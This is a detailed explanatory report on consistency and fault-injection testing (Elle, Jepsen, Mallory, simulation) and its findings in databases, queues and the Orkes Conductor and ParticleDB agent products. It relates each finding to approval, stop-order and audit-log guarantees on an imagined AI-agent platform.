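Kingsbury and Alvaro tried Elle on four databases, TiDB, YugabyteDB, FaunaDB and Dgraph. It found violations in all four, almost all of them previously unknown, and in three databases some appeared without any injected fault. A checker's speed matters because a rare violation is more likely to show up in a long history, so they also compared Elle with Knossos on simulated histories. With 40 or more concurrent processes, Knossos generally could not check 5,000 transactions within the 100-second limit. Elle's running time grew roughly in proportion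 to the history's length and hardly depended on concurrency. According to the current documentation, Elle can check 22 million transactions in about two minutes.

### What a pass leaves open

When a test reports a violation, anyone can inspect the counterexample. A pass is weaker evidence because it shows only that the checker found no violation in the histories it examined. After the last fixes to TigerBeetle, Kingsbury wrote that his findings were "consistent with" the database's guarantee of strict serializability, but cautioned that Jepsen tests can prove the presence of bugs, not their absence.

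Elle may miss violations that are in the history. If no client reads a list after the decisive write, as T3 did, there may be no contradiction for Elle to find. Elle also leaves out inferences that would take too long to compute. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Black-box Checking of Snapshot Isolation in Databases*, confirmed with Elle's developer that it misses some anomalies for this reason. Their own checker, PolySI, is complete for snapshot isolation, so it misses no violation within the kinds of history it covers. It found new violations in three production databases without any fault injection. But it needed up to four hours to check a million long transactions, and it checks only snapshot isolation.

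Other failures never occur during the test because the nemesis doesn't cause the sequence of events that would trigger them. Meng and Roychoudhury (2023), in *Greybox Fuzzing of Distributed Systems*, measured how much this matters. A fuzzer feeds a program random inputs to find failures, and a greybox fuzzer also uses some information about what happens inside the program. Their fuzzer, Mallory, extends Jepsen. It records events inside the servers and the messages between them, and condenses these into a summary of what happened before what. A learning algorithm then favours injecting faults that lead to new summaries.

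They compared Mallory with ordinary Jepsen tests on six widely used systems, including MongoDB and Redis, with ten runs of 24 hours each.

| Measure | Mallory | Jepsen |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct states reached | 54.27% more than Jepsen, on average | Baseline |
| Known bugs found, out of 16 | 14 | 9 |
| Previously unknown bugs found | 22 | 4 of the same 22 |

Random faults can miss many bugs because a failure may depend on a specific combination of events. One known bug in the database Dqlite occurs if, while a server is being removed from the group, the network splits and the leader crashes just after another server has condensed its log. Mallory found this bug after 8.7 hours on average, while Jepsen didn't find it in any of its ten runs.

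The comparison somewhat understates Jepsen's ability to find bugs. The developers of all six systems had already tested them with Jepsen, so the remaining bugs were disproportionately ones it tends to miss. A day of random faults is also a much weaker test than weeks of work by a person designing faults for one product. Still, these well-tested systems had 18 confirmed new bugs, and both tools were still reaching new states when the 24 hours ended. Both tools also missed two of the known bugs because the experiment did not include disk faults, and at least one of those bugs needed a disk failure. A pass therefore covers only the part of the test's fault model that the test explored.

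Another gap is predicate queries, which ask for every record that meets a condition. Huang and colleagues knew of no leading black-box checker, including their own, that handled them. Jepsen (2026) illustrates the difficulty using a query for all even numbers that returns nothing. The database may have run the query before item x existed, or x may have existed with the value 1. The two cases lead to different dependencies, and with many items there may be too many possible dependency graphs to check.

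The double refund is an example of this gap. "Find all payments under approval 7" is a query over a predicate, and its result depends on a payment that did not exist when the worker ran it. Testers could keep all the payments for an approval in one list, which Elle can check, but that would test a different query from the one the workers use. A database could pass Elle's test for serializability and still mishandle the query that claim A relies on.

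### When the checker is wrong

The checker is itself software that relies on other people's code. Jepsen's *Distributed Systems Safety Research* reports that release 0.3.15, of 16 October 2026, fixed a major safety bug in Elle's workload for plain values, which testers can use for databases that don't support lists. The bug came from two faults in Bifurcan, another programmer's data-structure library, which Kingsbury had described as "thoroughly tested" the year before.

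The same release fixed a broken library function for killing processes. If a test used such a function to crash a database, and the function failed without an error message, the database could pass without having crashed. Jepsen (2024) had earlier fixed a rare bug that could print operations in the history with the wrong data. Huang and colleagues found that Elle did not check a variant of snapshot isolation that it was supposed to check, and its developer then added the check.

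Such errors in the checker are easier to discover when they cause false alarms, because the supplier's engineers will look for the reported fault and fail to find it. When the checker misses a violation, the result looks like a pass, so anyone who cites a passed test in a safety case should record the version of the checker as well as that of the database. Jepsen saves the history of each test, so testers can run a corrected checker on old histories without repeating the test.

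### Testing in a simulated world

Because Jepsen uses real machines, a failure may depend on timing that nobody can reproduce. Deterministic simulation testing avoids this by running the database in a simulated environment, where the test controls the clock, the disks, the network and the order in which tasks run. All random choices follow from one starting number, the seed, so an engineer can reproduce a failure by running the test again with the same seed.

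TigerBeetle's engineers rely heavily on fault-injection testing. Their simulator runs a whole cluster of servers, corrupts its disks, skews its clocks, and loses or reorders its messages. When TigerBeetle paid Jepsen for an analysis, Kingsbury found only two safety faults, one of them minor, and credited the low number largely to the company's own testing. But he also found seven crashes, and the company's tests had missed some of these problems.

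The more serious safety fault affected queries with two conditions. In one test, a query for transfers with a certain ledger number and code returned one result instead of nine. Four of TigerBeetle's random test programs searched the relevant indexes, but none ran the faulty code. Two never combined two indexes, and the other two generated records that happened to sit next to each other in each index.

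Some of the crashes had a similar explanation. TigerBeetle's simulator damaged whole sectors of the disk, which made a checksum fail and started a repair. Kingsbury flipped single bits, including some in unused space that the checksum did not cover. In those cases the checksum passed, but a later check found the stray bit and the server shut down. Three more crashes occurred during upgrades between versions, which TigerBeetle's random tests had not covered.

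In the first two cases, the simulator could have found the fault, but the engineers had not given it the right data or the right kind of damage. Once they changed their tests, they could reproduce both faults. More runs of the old tests would have helped little. A second team helped because it made different assumptions about what to try.

Kingsbury could check these queries, despite the general problem with predicates, because TigerBeetle assigns every request a place in a single order and, unlike most databases, makes that order easy to obtain. He used Elle to confirm that the order agreed with the clock. He then ran the operations in that order through a model of the database, which was more than 1,600 lines long, and compared the model's answers with TigerBeetle's. If a write had timed out but its record appeared later, the record's timestamp showed when the write had taken effect.

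Operators could also lose data when repairing the system. TigerBeetle had no documented way to replace a server that had lost its disk, so Kingsbury's tests wiped the damaged server and let it copy the data from the others. In one run, five acknowledged transfers disappeared. TigerBeetle later added a dedicated recovery command and fixed or documented the other problems, except for the endless retries.

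Testers can now partly combine the two methods. Jepsen (2025) added support for fixed seeds and for running its tests inside Antithesis's simulation environment. Testers can then apply Jepsen's checkers to a database and replay a failure, but they still have to choose the operations and the faults.

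## What has the testing found in databases and message queues?

Jepsen has published at least 52 analyses of 40 products since 2013. Its public list contained 49 analyses in early March 2026, and it has since published a second analysis of the database MariaDB Galera Cluster and first analyses of Conductor and ParticleDB, two products from the company Orkes. Most of the 40 products are databases, message queues (which hold messages from one program until another collects them) or coordination services. MongoDB has had five analyses, eight other products have had two each, and the remaining 31 have had one. Of the summaries Jepsen has written of its analyses since July 2016, only the one for the database Datomic mentions no bug or broken promise.

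Some of those bugs are trivial, so their number alone is a poor measure of how serious they are. The bugs that matter most for containment fall into four groups: faults in healthy systems, data loss after crashes, default settings with weaker guarantees than advertised, and flaws in a protocol that several products share.

### Faults in healthy systems

Since version 9.1 (2011), PostgreSQL's Serializable level has added a check to snapshot isolation. When a chain of transactions contains two consecutive anti-dependencies, the database cancels a transaction in that chain.

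In 2020 Jepsen ran Elle's list test against PostgreSQL 12.3 on a single server, with almost all settings other than the isolation level at their defaults. In one two-minute run at the Serializable level, Elle found six cycles of anti-dependencies. The violations needed no crash or network fault. In one example, two transactions each created a row, and neither saw the other's. The double refund on the imagined platform has the same pattern, which PostgreSQL's check is meant to prevent.

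Peter Geoghegan, a PostgreSQL contributor, traced the fault to the check. If one transaction had created a row and another had updated it, the check could attribute both versions to the second transaction. It then looked for a conflict with the wrong transaction and allowed a commit it should have stopped. PostgreSQL's developers wrote a patch and a new test, and scheduled the fix for that August. They and Jepsen confirmed the fault in versions 9.5 and 10 through 13. The code had hardly changed since 2011, so apparently no version of PostgreSQL had ever guaranteed serializability.

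The fault had gone unnoticed through nine years of use and at least two sets of tests for this guarantee. Those tests ran a few cleverly chosen transactions, whereas Elle's workload generates random ones, including the mixture of inserts and updates that the check mishandled. In 2019 a "proven in use" argument for PostgreSQL would have looked excellent but been wrong about the property required by claim A (no sensitive action without a recorded approval). Every violation involved at least one newly inserted row, and the refund workers insert new rows. A developer who chose the right setting and waited for each commit before sending money could still have paid the customer twice.

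In May 2026, Kingsbury reported in *Possible G2-item at SERIALIZABLE* what looked like another violation, this time in PostgreSQL 18.4, occurring about once every 20 seconds. Andrey Borodin, who works on PostgreSQL, noticed that the test did not open a transaction for single-statement operations, so these ran at the weaker default isolation level. The anomalies disappeared once Kingsbury set the level for the whole session. Programmers of refund workers could easily make the same mistake.

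While investigating the report, however, Borodin and others found real gaps. For example, a program can tell PostgreSQL to insert a row unless one with the same key already exists. If the row exists, PostgreSQL writes nothing, and the serializability check doesn't record that the transaction read the row. Another transaction can delete the row at the same time, and both will commit even though no serial order explains the result. The developers were still working on fixes in June.

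Hosted databases can also behave differently from the software they are based on. Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL offers clusters that copy data across several data centres. An application can send any transaction to a primary endpoint, or send read-only ones to a separate reader endpoint. The strongest isolation level that both endpoints support is snapshot isolation. Kingsbury (2025), in *Amazon RDS for PostgreSQL 17.4*, tested whether the clusters provide it, running about 150 writing and 1,600 read-only transactions a second without injecting faults. He found a contradiction like the following one every few minutes.

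| Transaction | What it did |
|---|---|
| T1 | Appended 9 to list 89 |
| T2 | Saw the 9 in list 89, but found list 90 empty |
| T3 | Appended 11 to list 90 |
| T4 | Saw the 11 in list 90, appended 3 after it, but did not see the 9 in list 89 |

Under snapshot isolation, each transaction reads a snapshot from a start time *s*, and other transactions can see its changes from a commit time *c*. T2 saw T1's change, so c1 < s2. T2 missed T3's change, so s2 < c3. T4 saw T3's change, so c3 < s4, but it missed T1's, so s4 < c1. Together these give c1 < s2 < c3 < s4 < c1, which is impossible.

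Database researchers call this a long fork, because the data temporarily has two histories and each transaction reads from only one. Kingsbury found long forks and similar cycles in every version he tested, from 13.15 to 17.4, and had not seen them in standard PostgreSQL on one server. He describes the work as a cursory exploration and records no reply from Amazon. He suggests sending all transactions to the primary endpoint, or including at least one write in every transaction that matters for safety.

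The refund transaction on the imagined platform writes data, so it has to use the primary endpoint. Checks that a developer moves to the reader endpoint to save capacity are at greater risk. One worker might see that a reviewer has withdrawn an approval but not that an operator has ordered a stop, while another sees the stop order but not the withdrawal. The first worker could then start a new action, violating claim B (no new action after a stop order). Even without this fault, snapshot isolation would be too weak for a stop flag because it lets a transaction work from an old snapshot.

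### Acknowledged data that disappears

NATS is a messaging system whose JetStream subsystem stores messages durably. Jepsen (2026) summarises December 2025 tests of version 2.12.1, in which JetStream lost acknowledged messages after file corruption and after simulated failures of whole machines. By default, JetStream forced data to disk once every two minutes rather than before acknowledging each message, so for a time every copy of an acknowledged message could exist only in memory.

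A cluster of several servers should protect against this, because the others still have the message if one loses power. But Jepsen found that a single power failure could be enough if it coincided with a network fault or a paused process. With three servers, a loss could happen as follows:

1. A network fault cuts off server 3. Servers 1 and 2 receive a log entry, and the cluster acknowledges it because two of the three have it.
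2. Server 2 loses power before the entry reaches its disk. Only server 1 still has the entry.
3. Server 2 restarts. Servers 2 and 3 can now reach each other, but neither can reach server 1.
4. Servers 2 and 3 form a majority, so they continue without the entry.

When server 1 returns, the cluster may discard the entry, or its servers may keep disagreeing about what the stream contains, which is known as split-brain. Jepsen observed both failures. If the imagined platform kept its audit log in a JetStream stream, claim C (every action is in the log) would be false after step 4, even though the worker had waited for an acknowledgement.

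Synadia, the company that develops NATS, replied in *Jepsen: NATS 2.12.1* (Twigg, 2025). It had already fixed one reported fault, which deleted a whole stream after process kills in some 2.10 versions, and version 2.12.3 improved how clusters add and remove servers. It was still working on how servers handle corrupted files. A server that finds a damaged block cuts off the rest of that block and carries on, even if other servers hold good copies. Synadia plans to make servers fetch the missing data from one another. The durability guarantee failed for only part of the fault model. As Twigg correctly points out, Jepsen saw no data loss in version 2.12.1 from simple network splits, pauses or process crashes.

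MariaDB Galera Cluster did worse. MariaDB advertises "no lost transactions", instant copying of changes to every server, and an isolation level between Serializable and Repeatable Read. In *MariaDB Galera Cluster 12.1.2*, Kingsbury (2026) tested three-server clusters and found that none of these promises held.

He started with a configuration that MariaDB's guide called "a safer, recommended option with Galera Cluster". In this configuration, servers don't force their logs to disk at every commit. According to the guide, a server that lost data could always recover it from another. When all three servers crashed at about the same time in the tests, committed data regularly vanished. In one run, clients had read a list ending in 53, 56, 57, 58, 71. After the restart, all five numbers were missing and new ones had taken their place. MariaDB's advice relied on servers failing independently,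 but flooding, lightning or a cooling failure can bring down all the servers of a real cluster together, which is called a common-cause failure.

With the stricter disk setting, losses became much rarer but did not stop. In one run with crashes and network splits, the cluster lost about nineteen seconds of committed writes to four lists. The other two faults occurred without a crash.

| Fault | What it took | Status at MariaDB | Claim at risk |
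|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of committed data at the recommended setting | Crashes of all servers in quick succession | Unresolved when Kingsbury published in March 2026 | C |
| Loss of committed data at the stricter setting | Crashes and network splits, once every few hours of testing | Critical, work stalled in November 2026 | C |
| Lost update | Nothing | Scheduled for the third quarter of 2026 | A |
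| Stale read: a transaction misses data committed before it began | Nothing, every few minutes of testing | Critical, unresolved, awaiting feedback | B |

The statuses of the rarer data loss, the lost updates and the stale reads come from their separate entries in MariaDB's public bug tracker.

The lost update is a particular problem for claim A. A careful developer who knows that snapshot isolation allows write skew might make each worker mark the approval itself as used. Both workers would then change the same record, so snapshot isolation should cancel one of them, but Galera can let both commit. Other users had reported the same anomaly in version 10.7.3 years earlier, in MariaDB's *Lost update anomaly found in Galera-Maria cluster*. In 2015, Kingsbury had found that Galera's original developer intentionally left out the rule that prevents it, while still advertising snapshot isolation.

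### Defaults weaker than the headline

JetStream's two-minute interval is a default that operators can shorten, or they can make the server write every message to disk before continuing. Twigg defends the default by arguing that customers have different needs, that much of the data in messaging systems is short-lived, and that forcing each write to disk slows the system. He adds that servers in separate data centres are unlikely to lose power together. After Jepsen's report, Synadia explained the setting more clearly in its documentation.

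Synadia's choice is reasonable for many customers, but not for an audit log. If the imagined platform carries out 20 actions a second, up to 2,400 log entries may be waiting to be written to disk at any time. Developers who don't know about the setting won't see the risk, because the default passes every test that doesn't cut the power.

MongoDB, a database that stores documents instead of tables, shows how complicated such settings can become. In 2020 its makers advertised "full ACID transactions" (atomicity, consistency, isolation and durability, the traditional guarantees of a database) and, in more technical documents, promised snapshot isolation. Users controlled the actual guarantees with two settings. The write concern determines how many servers must confirm a write before MongoDB reports success to the application. The read concern determines how settled data must be before a read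 may return it.

*MongoDB 4.2.6* (Kingsbury, 2020) explains that, by default, MongoDB acknowledged a write once one server had confirmed it. If that server failed before passing the write on, the cluster could discard the write. Applications could ask for confirmation by a majority of servers, but transactions ignored safe settings on a database or a collection of documents and used weaker defaults. In one 30-second test with a network split, acknowledged updates to eight documents disappeared. Snapshot isolation required the right read and write concern on each transaction, even on transactions that wrote nothing.

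MongoDB documented most of this behaviour, but few users seem to have acted on it. The company's figures suggested that about 80% of customers of its hosted service kept the default write concern and 99.6% kept the default read concern. Kingsbury also looked at tutorials and found that most examples, including MongoDB's own, used settings that could lose data.

He then repeated the tests at the strongest settings. Healthy clusters appeared to provide snapshot isolation. But during network splits, some lists contained the same number twice although a client had appended it only once, and one transaction read a value it had not yet written. He suspected that MongoDB was automatically retrying transactions that had already taken effect, and found that users could not turn the retries off. Within two weeks, MongoDB confirmed a bug in its retry mechanism and planned a patch for version 4.2.8.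 It also made majority confirmation the default from version 5.0. Pachot (2025) objects in *Isolation Level for MongoDB Multi-Document Transactions (Strong Consistency)* that people still repeat criticisms from old Jepsen reports about problems MongoDB has since fixed.

The objection is fair for the duplicated writes, which could have broken claim A by applying one refund twice, and for the default that undermined claim C. But claim A would have failed on MongoDB 4.2.6 even without a bug, because snapshot isolation permits the double refund. In one test of a healthy cluster at the strongest settings, 1,461 of 13,914 transactions were part of cycles that are impossible in any serial order. None of these cycles violated the guarantees in MongoDB's technical documents.

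### One protocol, many products

Kafka is a widely used system for storing and distributing streams of messages. Other companies sell products that use Kafka's protocol for communication between client and server, so customers can switch without rewriting their applications. One of these is Buf's Bufstream. In 2024, Jepsen and Buf found five problems in Bufstream 0.1.0, including the loss of acknowledged messages in healthy clusters. Buf had fixed all five by version 0.1.3.

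The same tests led to the discovery of a more serious flaw in Kafka's transactions, which are supposed to make a group of messages take effect together or not at all. The protocol depends on messages arriving in order, but the client sends them over separate connections to different servers and automatically retries those that seem to have failed. Suppose a client sends a command to commit its first transaction. The command is slow to arrive, so the client sends it again, and the second copy succeeds. The client starts another transaction and has written half of it when the first copy arrives. The late command doesn't identify which transaction it belongs to, so the server commits the half-finished one.

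Jepsen's tests found that committed messages could be lost, cancelled messages could take effect, and some parts of a transaction could take effect without the others. A worker on the imagined platform might use one transaction to mark an approval as used and add the refund to a queue of payments. If only the refund takes effect, the approval still looks unused and another worker can use it again, contrary to claim A. Claim C fails if the platform writes its log in the same kind of transaction and a committed entry disappears.

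Buf could not repair this alone, because a compatible product has to accept the commands that Kafka clients send. When Jepsen published its findings, the flaws remained in Kafka, Bufstream and presumably other compatible systems. After its own analysis in 2022, Redpanda, which makes another compatible product, fixed faults in its software but similarly attributed the remaining consistency findings to unusual properties of the Kafka protocol. Buying from a different supplier may therefore not help, and keeping a second copy of the log in another Kafka-compatible product would not help if both copies rely on the same kind of transaction.

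Buf summed up the analysis for customers as "a clean bill of health". That is roughly true of the faults specific to Bufstream, once fixed, but it would have misled customers who used transactions. According to Buf, CoreWeave, a cloud company that serves AI developers, has since added Bufstream to its internal platform for two products, one of which is Weave, a tool for tracing what AI applications do.

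### Guarantees that held

The best result for claim B comes from etcd, a small, dependable store for settings that many machines need to agree on. Kubernetes, the most common software for running programs across a cluster of machines, keeps its records in etcd. The project promises strict serializability, which means that operations appear to happen one at a time, in an order that agrees with the clock. An early version, etcd 0.4.1, broke that promise. Jepsen found in 2014 that it returned old values by default because of an optimisation in how it handled reads.

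In 2020 Jepsen tested etcd 3.4.3 with paused and crashed processes, wrong clocks, network splits, and servers joining and leaving the cluster. The etcd project quotes Jepsen as observing only strictly serializable behaviour for reads, writes and transactions on several keys. Watches, which notify a program whenever a value changes, also delivered every change to a key in order, apart from one undocumented special case at the beginning of the history. A stop flag stored in etcd 3.4.3 would therefore have had strong test evidence behind it for all these faults, even with the default settings. However, the same analysis found etcd's locks unsafe, and Jepsen later traced other anomalies to a faulty client library. The project has since built its own robustness tests, which record what clients observe and check it against a model.

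Datomic, a database that keeps the full history of its data, turned out to be stronger than its makers claimed. Jepsen analysed it in 2024 with the Brazilian digital bank Nubank. Transactions appeared serializable, and each client also saw the effects of its own earlier transactions. Transactions that updated data, considered on their own, also appeared to take effect in real-time order. On this evidence, Datomic could prevent the double refund.

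Most databases run the steps of a transaction in sequence, so each step sees the results of the one before. Datomic treats them as if they all happened at once. Suppose a function adds a refund only if the customer's total refunds stay at or below 500 euros. For a customer with no earlier refunds, a programmer calls the function twice in one transaction, for 300 euros each time. Both calls see the total from before the transaction, so both add 300 euros, and the customer ends up with 600. Datomic's documentation describes this behaviour, so it doesn't violate a guarantee. A developer used to other databases could still build a faulty approval check on a database that passed every test.

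### How far the record generalises

Jepsen analyses some products because a supplier or a foundation pays, and others because a researcher is curious about a claim, so its subjects are not a random sample. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation paid for the analysis of etcd, but Jepsen was not paid for its work on PostgreSQL, Amazon RDS, MongoDB 4.2.6 or Galera. When it is paid, Jepsen can read the documentation more closely, test more aggressively and spend longer looking for causes with the supplier.

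It is hard to tell which way supplier funding skews the results. A supplier who pays for an analysis probably cares more than most about correctness, but the harder tests also find more problems. Comparing totals would also be misleading, because the 21 issues Jepsen reported in Redis-Raft and the 22 in Capela were in early builds that few people could have been using. Jepsen's contracts have given it final approval over the text since 2016, including when a paying supplier shares the byline. Suppliers have more influence over how their own customers hear about the results. According to Kingsbury, MongoDB's page about an earlier analysis covered only the results that the database had passed, and left out that it could lose data by default.

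Most of the record is also out of date, because suppliers usually fix the faults Jepsen reports. The 2020 fault in PostgreSQL is no reason to distrust a current version, though Galera, which still has open tickets, is an exception. Good results also become outdated. Jepsen's good result for etcd applies to version 3.4.3, and Jepsen lists no tests after 2013 for Cassandra or ZooKeeper, both still widely used.

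A favourable finding may even have been wrong when it was made. In 2015 Jepsen concluded that writes to MongoDB 2.6.7 appeared safe if a majority of servers confirmed them. Jepsen's *MongoDB 3.4.0-rc3* withdrew that conclusion after new tests showed that the replication protocol could lose such writes because of a flaw in its design. MongoDB had already written a replacement protocol. Jepsen found bugs in that too, and the company fixed them.

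The tests don't measure how often these systems fail in normal service, because testers concentrate many transactions on a few records and cause more crashes in an hour than most clusters suffer in a year. Kingsbury thinks the rarer of Galera's two kinds of data loss is unlikely to affect production users, and he notes in the MongoDB report that many applications never run the combinations of transactions in which an anomaly would do harm. MongoDB's researchers defended weak settings on similar grounds, arguing that failovers (switches to a standby server) are infrequent and usually lose little data. This argument is stronger for a shop than for a control system, where the missing record may be the one that explains an incident. Agents that retry the same task may also compete for the same records much more often than human customers do.

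How often a fault appears also depends heavily on the machines. *Losing data is harder than I expected* (2025) describes thousands of minutes of crash tests on PostgreSQL clusters, using Jepsen's software. When the main server did not wait for its replicas to confirm a write, about half of the runs on one type of Azure machine lost data. Losses were rarer on other hardware, with a third server, or with fewer simultaneous clients. When the main server waited, no run lost data. A developer who wants a figure for claim C therefore has to measure it on the platform's own machines, with its own settings and load.

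## What did tests of systems built for AI agents find?

Most products that Jepsen has tested are general-purpose databases and queues that were not designed for AI agents. In October 2026, Jepsen published two analyses of software sold for running agents. Orkes makes both products and paid for the analyses. Conductor is a workflow engine, and ParticleDB is a database that Orkes first wrote to store Conductor's data.

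### One product for approvals, retries and history

Orkes calls each step of a workflow a task. *Orkes Conductor 5.3.2* (Kingsbury, 2026) gives the example of adopting a cat, where the tasks are an application form, a visit to the vet and vaccination records. Each adoption is a separate run of the workflow with its own ID, and each attempt at a task also has an ID.

Netflix built Conductor and released its code in 2016. Orkes, whose founders helped build Conductor at Netflix, now leads the foundation that maintains the open-source edition. Kingsbury tested Orkes Conductor, an extended version that Orkes sells.

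According to Orkes' *Agentic Workflow Engine*, an agent framework can keep the reasoning, prompts and planning, while Conductor "owns the execution path". That path includes task queues, timeouts, tool call routing, human approval and audit history. Orkes' *The Agentic Orchestration Platform* says that agents do well in demonstrations but fail in production, and calls orchestration the missing layer that makes them reliable.

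If the imagined platform used Conductor in this way, the same engine would hold the approvals, cancel work after a stop order, and keep the history. Claims A (no sensitive action without a recorded approval), B (no new action after a stop order) and C (every action is in the log) would all depend on it. One fault in the engine could make all three claims false, which is known as a common-cause failure.

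### What Orkes promises

Conductor's first guarantee is at-least-once delivery, meaning that every task reaches a worker one or more times. According to Conductor OSS's *Durable Execution Semantics*, part of the open-source edition's documentation, if a worker acts on the outside world and crashes before it reports back, the engine waits for a time limit to pass and gives the task to another worker, which acts again. The documentation tells programmers to make such tasks idempotent, meaning that doing them twice has the same effect as doing them once. The double refund on the imagined platform would not breach this guarantee, because preventing it is the programmer's job.

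The second guarantee is that a workflow, once started, will eventually end if its tasks do. It may succeed, fail, time out or be terminated. The guarantee includes no deadline. Kingsbury found a problem that could significantly delay workflows, but judged it consistent with Conductor's design and saw no need for a fix. Such a delay matters more if the workflow is meant to withdraw an agent's access.

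Orkes also says that each instance of a task has at most one visible successful execution. Two workers may both finish the same task, but once one result becomes visible, no program will read a different one. In the double refund, the workflow would show payment 501 or 502, but never both. An auditor who added up the visible results would count 500 euros, although the bank had sent 1,000.

### How the test checked whether tasks had run

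Kingsbury used clusters of ten machines, arranged to resemble Orkes's usual deployments. One machine ran PostgreSQL as the database. Redis, a fast data store, served as the queue and ran either on one machine or as a cluster. He divided the remaining machines evenly among Conductor's servers, its standard workers and a worker program written for the test.

The test workflow had one task, in which the worker slept for up to 30 seconds to simulate real work and then returned a random value. Each workflow had a unique input, so Kingsbury could tell one run from another. The worker reported every execution directly to the test program, including the time, the input it received and its intended output.

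These reports gave Kingsbury a record that did not pass through Conductor, so he could compare Conductor's record of a workflow with the worker's record of whether the task had run. A tester who looked only at Conductor's workflow statuses could not have detected a false "completed". Anyone who uses a workflow engine's history as the audit log has the same problem, because the engine that makes the mistake also writes the log.

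### Workflows that disappeared or never ran

Kingsbury tested four versions of Conductor, from 5.3.2 to the pre-release 5.5.0-rc2, and found three serious faults. Conductor could permanently abandon a workflow, forget it, or mark it as completed although its tasks had never run. Jepsen adds that these were acknowledged workflows, so the program that started them had received confirmation that they would go ahead.

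These faults contradict the promises that every task reaches a worker and every started workflow ends. The open-source documentation states that "a task is never silently lost". Orkes describes the two editions as "100% compatible", meaning that customers can move their workflows from one to the other. This doesn't show whether the open-source edition has the same faults.

Jepsen's test did not include approvals or safety checks, so we can only infer how the false completions would affect them. The effect depends largely on how a developer arranges the steps. Suppose the imagined platform puts an entire refund into one workflow, which checks the account, asks a reviewer for approval and pays the customer. If Conductor marks the workflow as completed without running any of these tasks, the record is wrong and the customer receives nothing, but no money moves without approval.

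The result could be much worse if the check and the approval form a separate workflow that several products share. A payment program starts that workflow, waits for the status "completed" and then sends the money. If that status were false, the program would send the money although no check had run and no reviewer had seen the request. Claim A would be false, and the workflow's status would give no sign of the failure.

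A real approval step might not fail in this way. In the open-source edition, a task that waits for a person stays in progress until a signal arrives, and the contents of the signal become the task's output. Kingsbury's workflow contained only an ordinary worker task, so his results don't show whether Conductor could skip an approval step. The payment program could also guard against a skipped approval by refusing to pay unless the output contained an approval number that it could look up, since a task that never ran couldn't have obtained one.

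Abandoned and forgotten workflows are mainly a danger when the workflow is a safeguard. A forgotten refund annoys the customer. But an operator might start a workflow to shut down several hundred agents, receive an acknowledgement and turn to something else. If Conductor then abandoned the workflow, the agents would keep running and claim B would fail. The operator would find out only by checking the agents.

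Kingsbury also found that Conductor ran the same task concurrently more often than expected. At-least-once delivery allows this, but concurrent runs led to the double refund, and the more often they happen, the more chances a flawed worker program has to do harm. Four minor issues concerned the command that starts a workflow, which could return an error or an empty ID.

Orkes released version 5.5.6 with patches for all three serious faults. The release also made concurrent execution less frequent and fixed two of the four problems with starting workflows, while the other two remained under investigation. However, the latest version Kingsbury lists as tested is 5.5.0-rc2, so a customer's assurance that the patches in 5.5.6 work is argued rather than demonstrated. Jepsen has published its test program, so a customer with ten machines could also get demonstrated assurance by running it on the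 new release.

### ParticleDB's published claims

ParticleDB combines an SQL database, a key-value store, vector search (which finds items with similar meanings) and live analytics, with a focus on AI agents. Kingsbury (2026) explains in *ParticleDB 1.1.4* that this combination is attractive because applications often spread their data over several systems. The contents of those systems become inconsistent with each other, and running one transaction across all of them is still an open research problem. A single database could in principle help the imagined platform avoid some of these problems, for example by keeping approvals, payments and the agents' working data under one set of rules.

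Orkes made strong claims about those rules on its website. Kingsbury quotes these claims from copies of the site saved on 18 May 2026, more than five months before his report appeared.

| What Orkes published | What Kingsbury found |
|---|---|
| "Full ACID" | The text immediately below offered only snapshot isolation, and the last build he tested still lost committed writes |
| "Formally proven" | No specification was available during the tests |
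| "Jepsen-safe", for two of the database's modes | The documentation did not explain the term, and faults remained in both modes |

The first claim contradicts itself even without a test, because snapshot isolation, which permits the double refund, is not full isolation.

The second claim referred to a proof in TLA+, a language in which engineers describe a system's design so that software can check it. Kingsbury had no specification to read, so he could not tell which properties had been proved or whether the proof described ParticleDB as built. He does not say that no proof existed, but TLA+ proofs are rare. According to *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a post on the distributed systems blog Metadata, almost everyone who uses TLA+ checks small configurations automatically instead. A customer could reasonably have asked to see the specification before trusting the claim.

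"Jepsen-safe" is an odd label because Jepsen checks a product against its makers' claims. A database that promised very little could do well and still be useless for approvals. The label therefore means something only if the documentation states what each mode guarantees, and ParticleDB's did not. It described the default mode, for example, as "safe under concurrency". Kingsbury thought this might mean serializable, but the technical description next to it also fit much weaker guarantees.

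Another database maker, ArcadeDB, used Jepsen's name more carefully. It wrote 34 tests with Jepsen's tools, reported that its product passed all of them, and published the tests and the method. It stated at the start that this was not an official Jepsen analysis. The result is still a supplier's account of its own product, but customers can inspect and repeat the tests.

ParticleDB's documentation would have caused trouble even for a careful developer. PostgreSQL users request a stricter isolation level with a standard command. ParticleDB accepts connections from programs written for PostgreSQL, but it rejected or ignored this command, sometimes accepting the request and silently disregarding it. The actual level depended on an option the operator chose when starting the server. Suppose the company behind the imagined platform had fixed its refund workers by making them request Serializable.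 If it then moved them to ParticleDB, the request could appear to succeed but have no effect.

The documentation was also inconsistent about durability. The database forced its log to disk for every transaction in `sync` mode, and once for several transactions together in `groupsync` mode. One page described `sync` as more durable, but according to the program's help text, commits in `groupsync` also waited for the disk, and an internal guide for operators described the two modes as equally durable. Grouping doesn't weaken durability if the database acknowledges a transaction only after the shared write has finished. But a developer who needed claim C to hold could not have told from these descriptions whether `groupsync` was good enough.

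### Ninety-six issues

Kingsbury began with version 1.1.4 and reported 96 issues during the work. Some were familiar, such as crashes, deadlocks and lost data. In stranger cases, text turned into integers, columns got mixed up, and deleted tables came back distorted. Some rows were partly invisible, and users could not delete them.

Most of these issues appeared with one server, one client and no injected faults. Isolation guarantees hardly apply with only one client, but the issues could still have damaged an audit log. An entry might survive on disk but no longer contain what the worker wrote. Under suppliers' usual definition of durability, that would not count as a loss.

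By the last build that Kingsbury tested, 1.1.18.11.rc-22, all but ten issues appeared resolved. The remaining ones included some of the most serious for control infrastructure:

- In the default mode, `occ`, the database lost committed writes during normal operation.
- In `serializable`, the strictest mode, it allowed lost updates.
- The same mode allowed internal anomalies, which are contradictions within a single transaction, such as a read that misses what the transaction itself has just written.

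On the imagined platform, the fault in the default mode would threaten claim C directly, since a committed log entry could vanish on a healthy server. It could also lead to a second refund, because a worker checking for earlier payments would not find one that the database had lost. The strictest mode would not have been enough, because a lost update could still let two workers use the same approval, as in Galera.

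These were also the modes labeled "Jepsen-safe". The label applied to `occ` and `table-2pl`, and the program's help text described `serializable` as another name for `table-2pl`.

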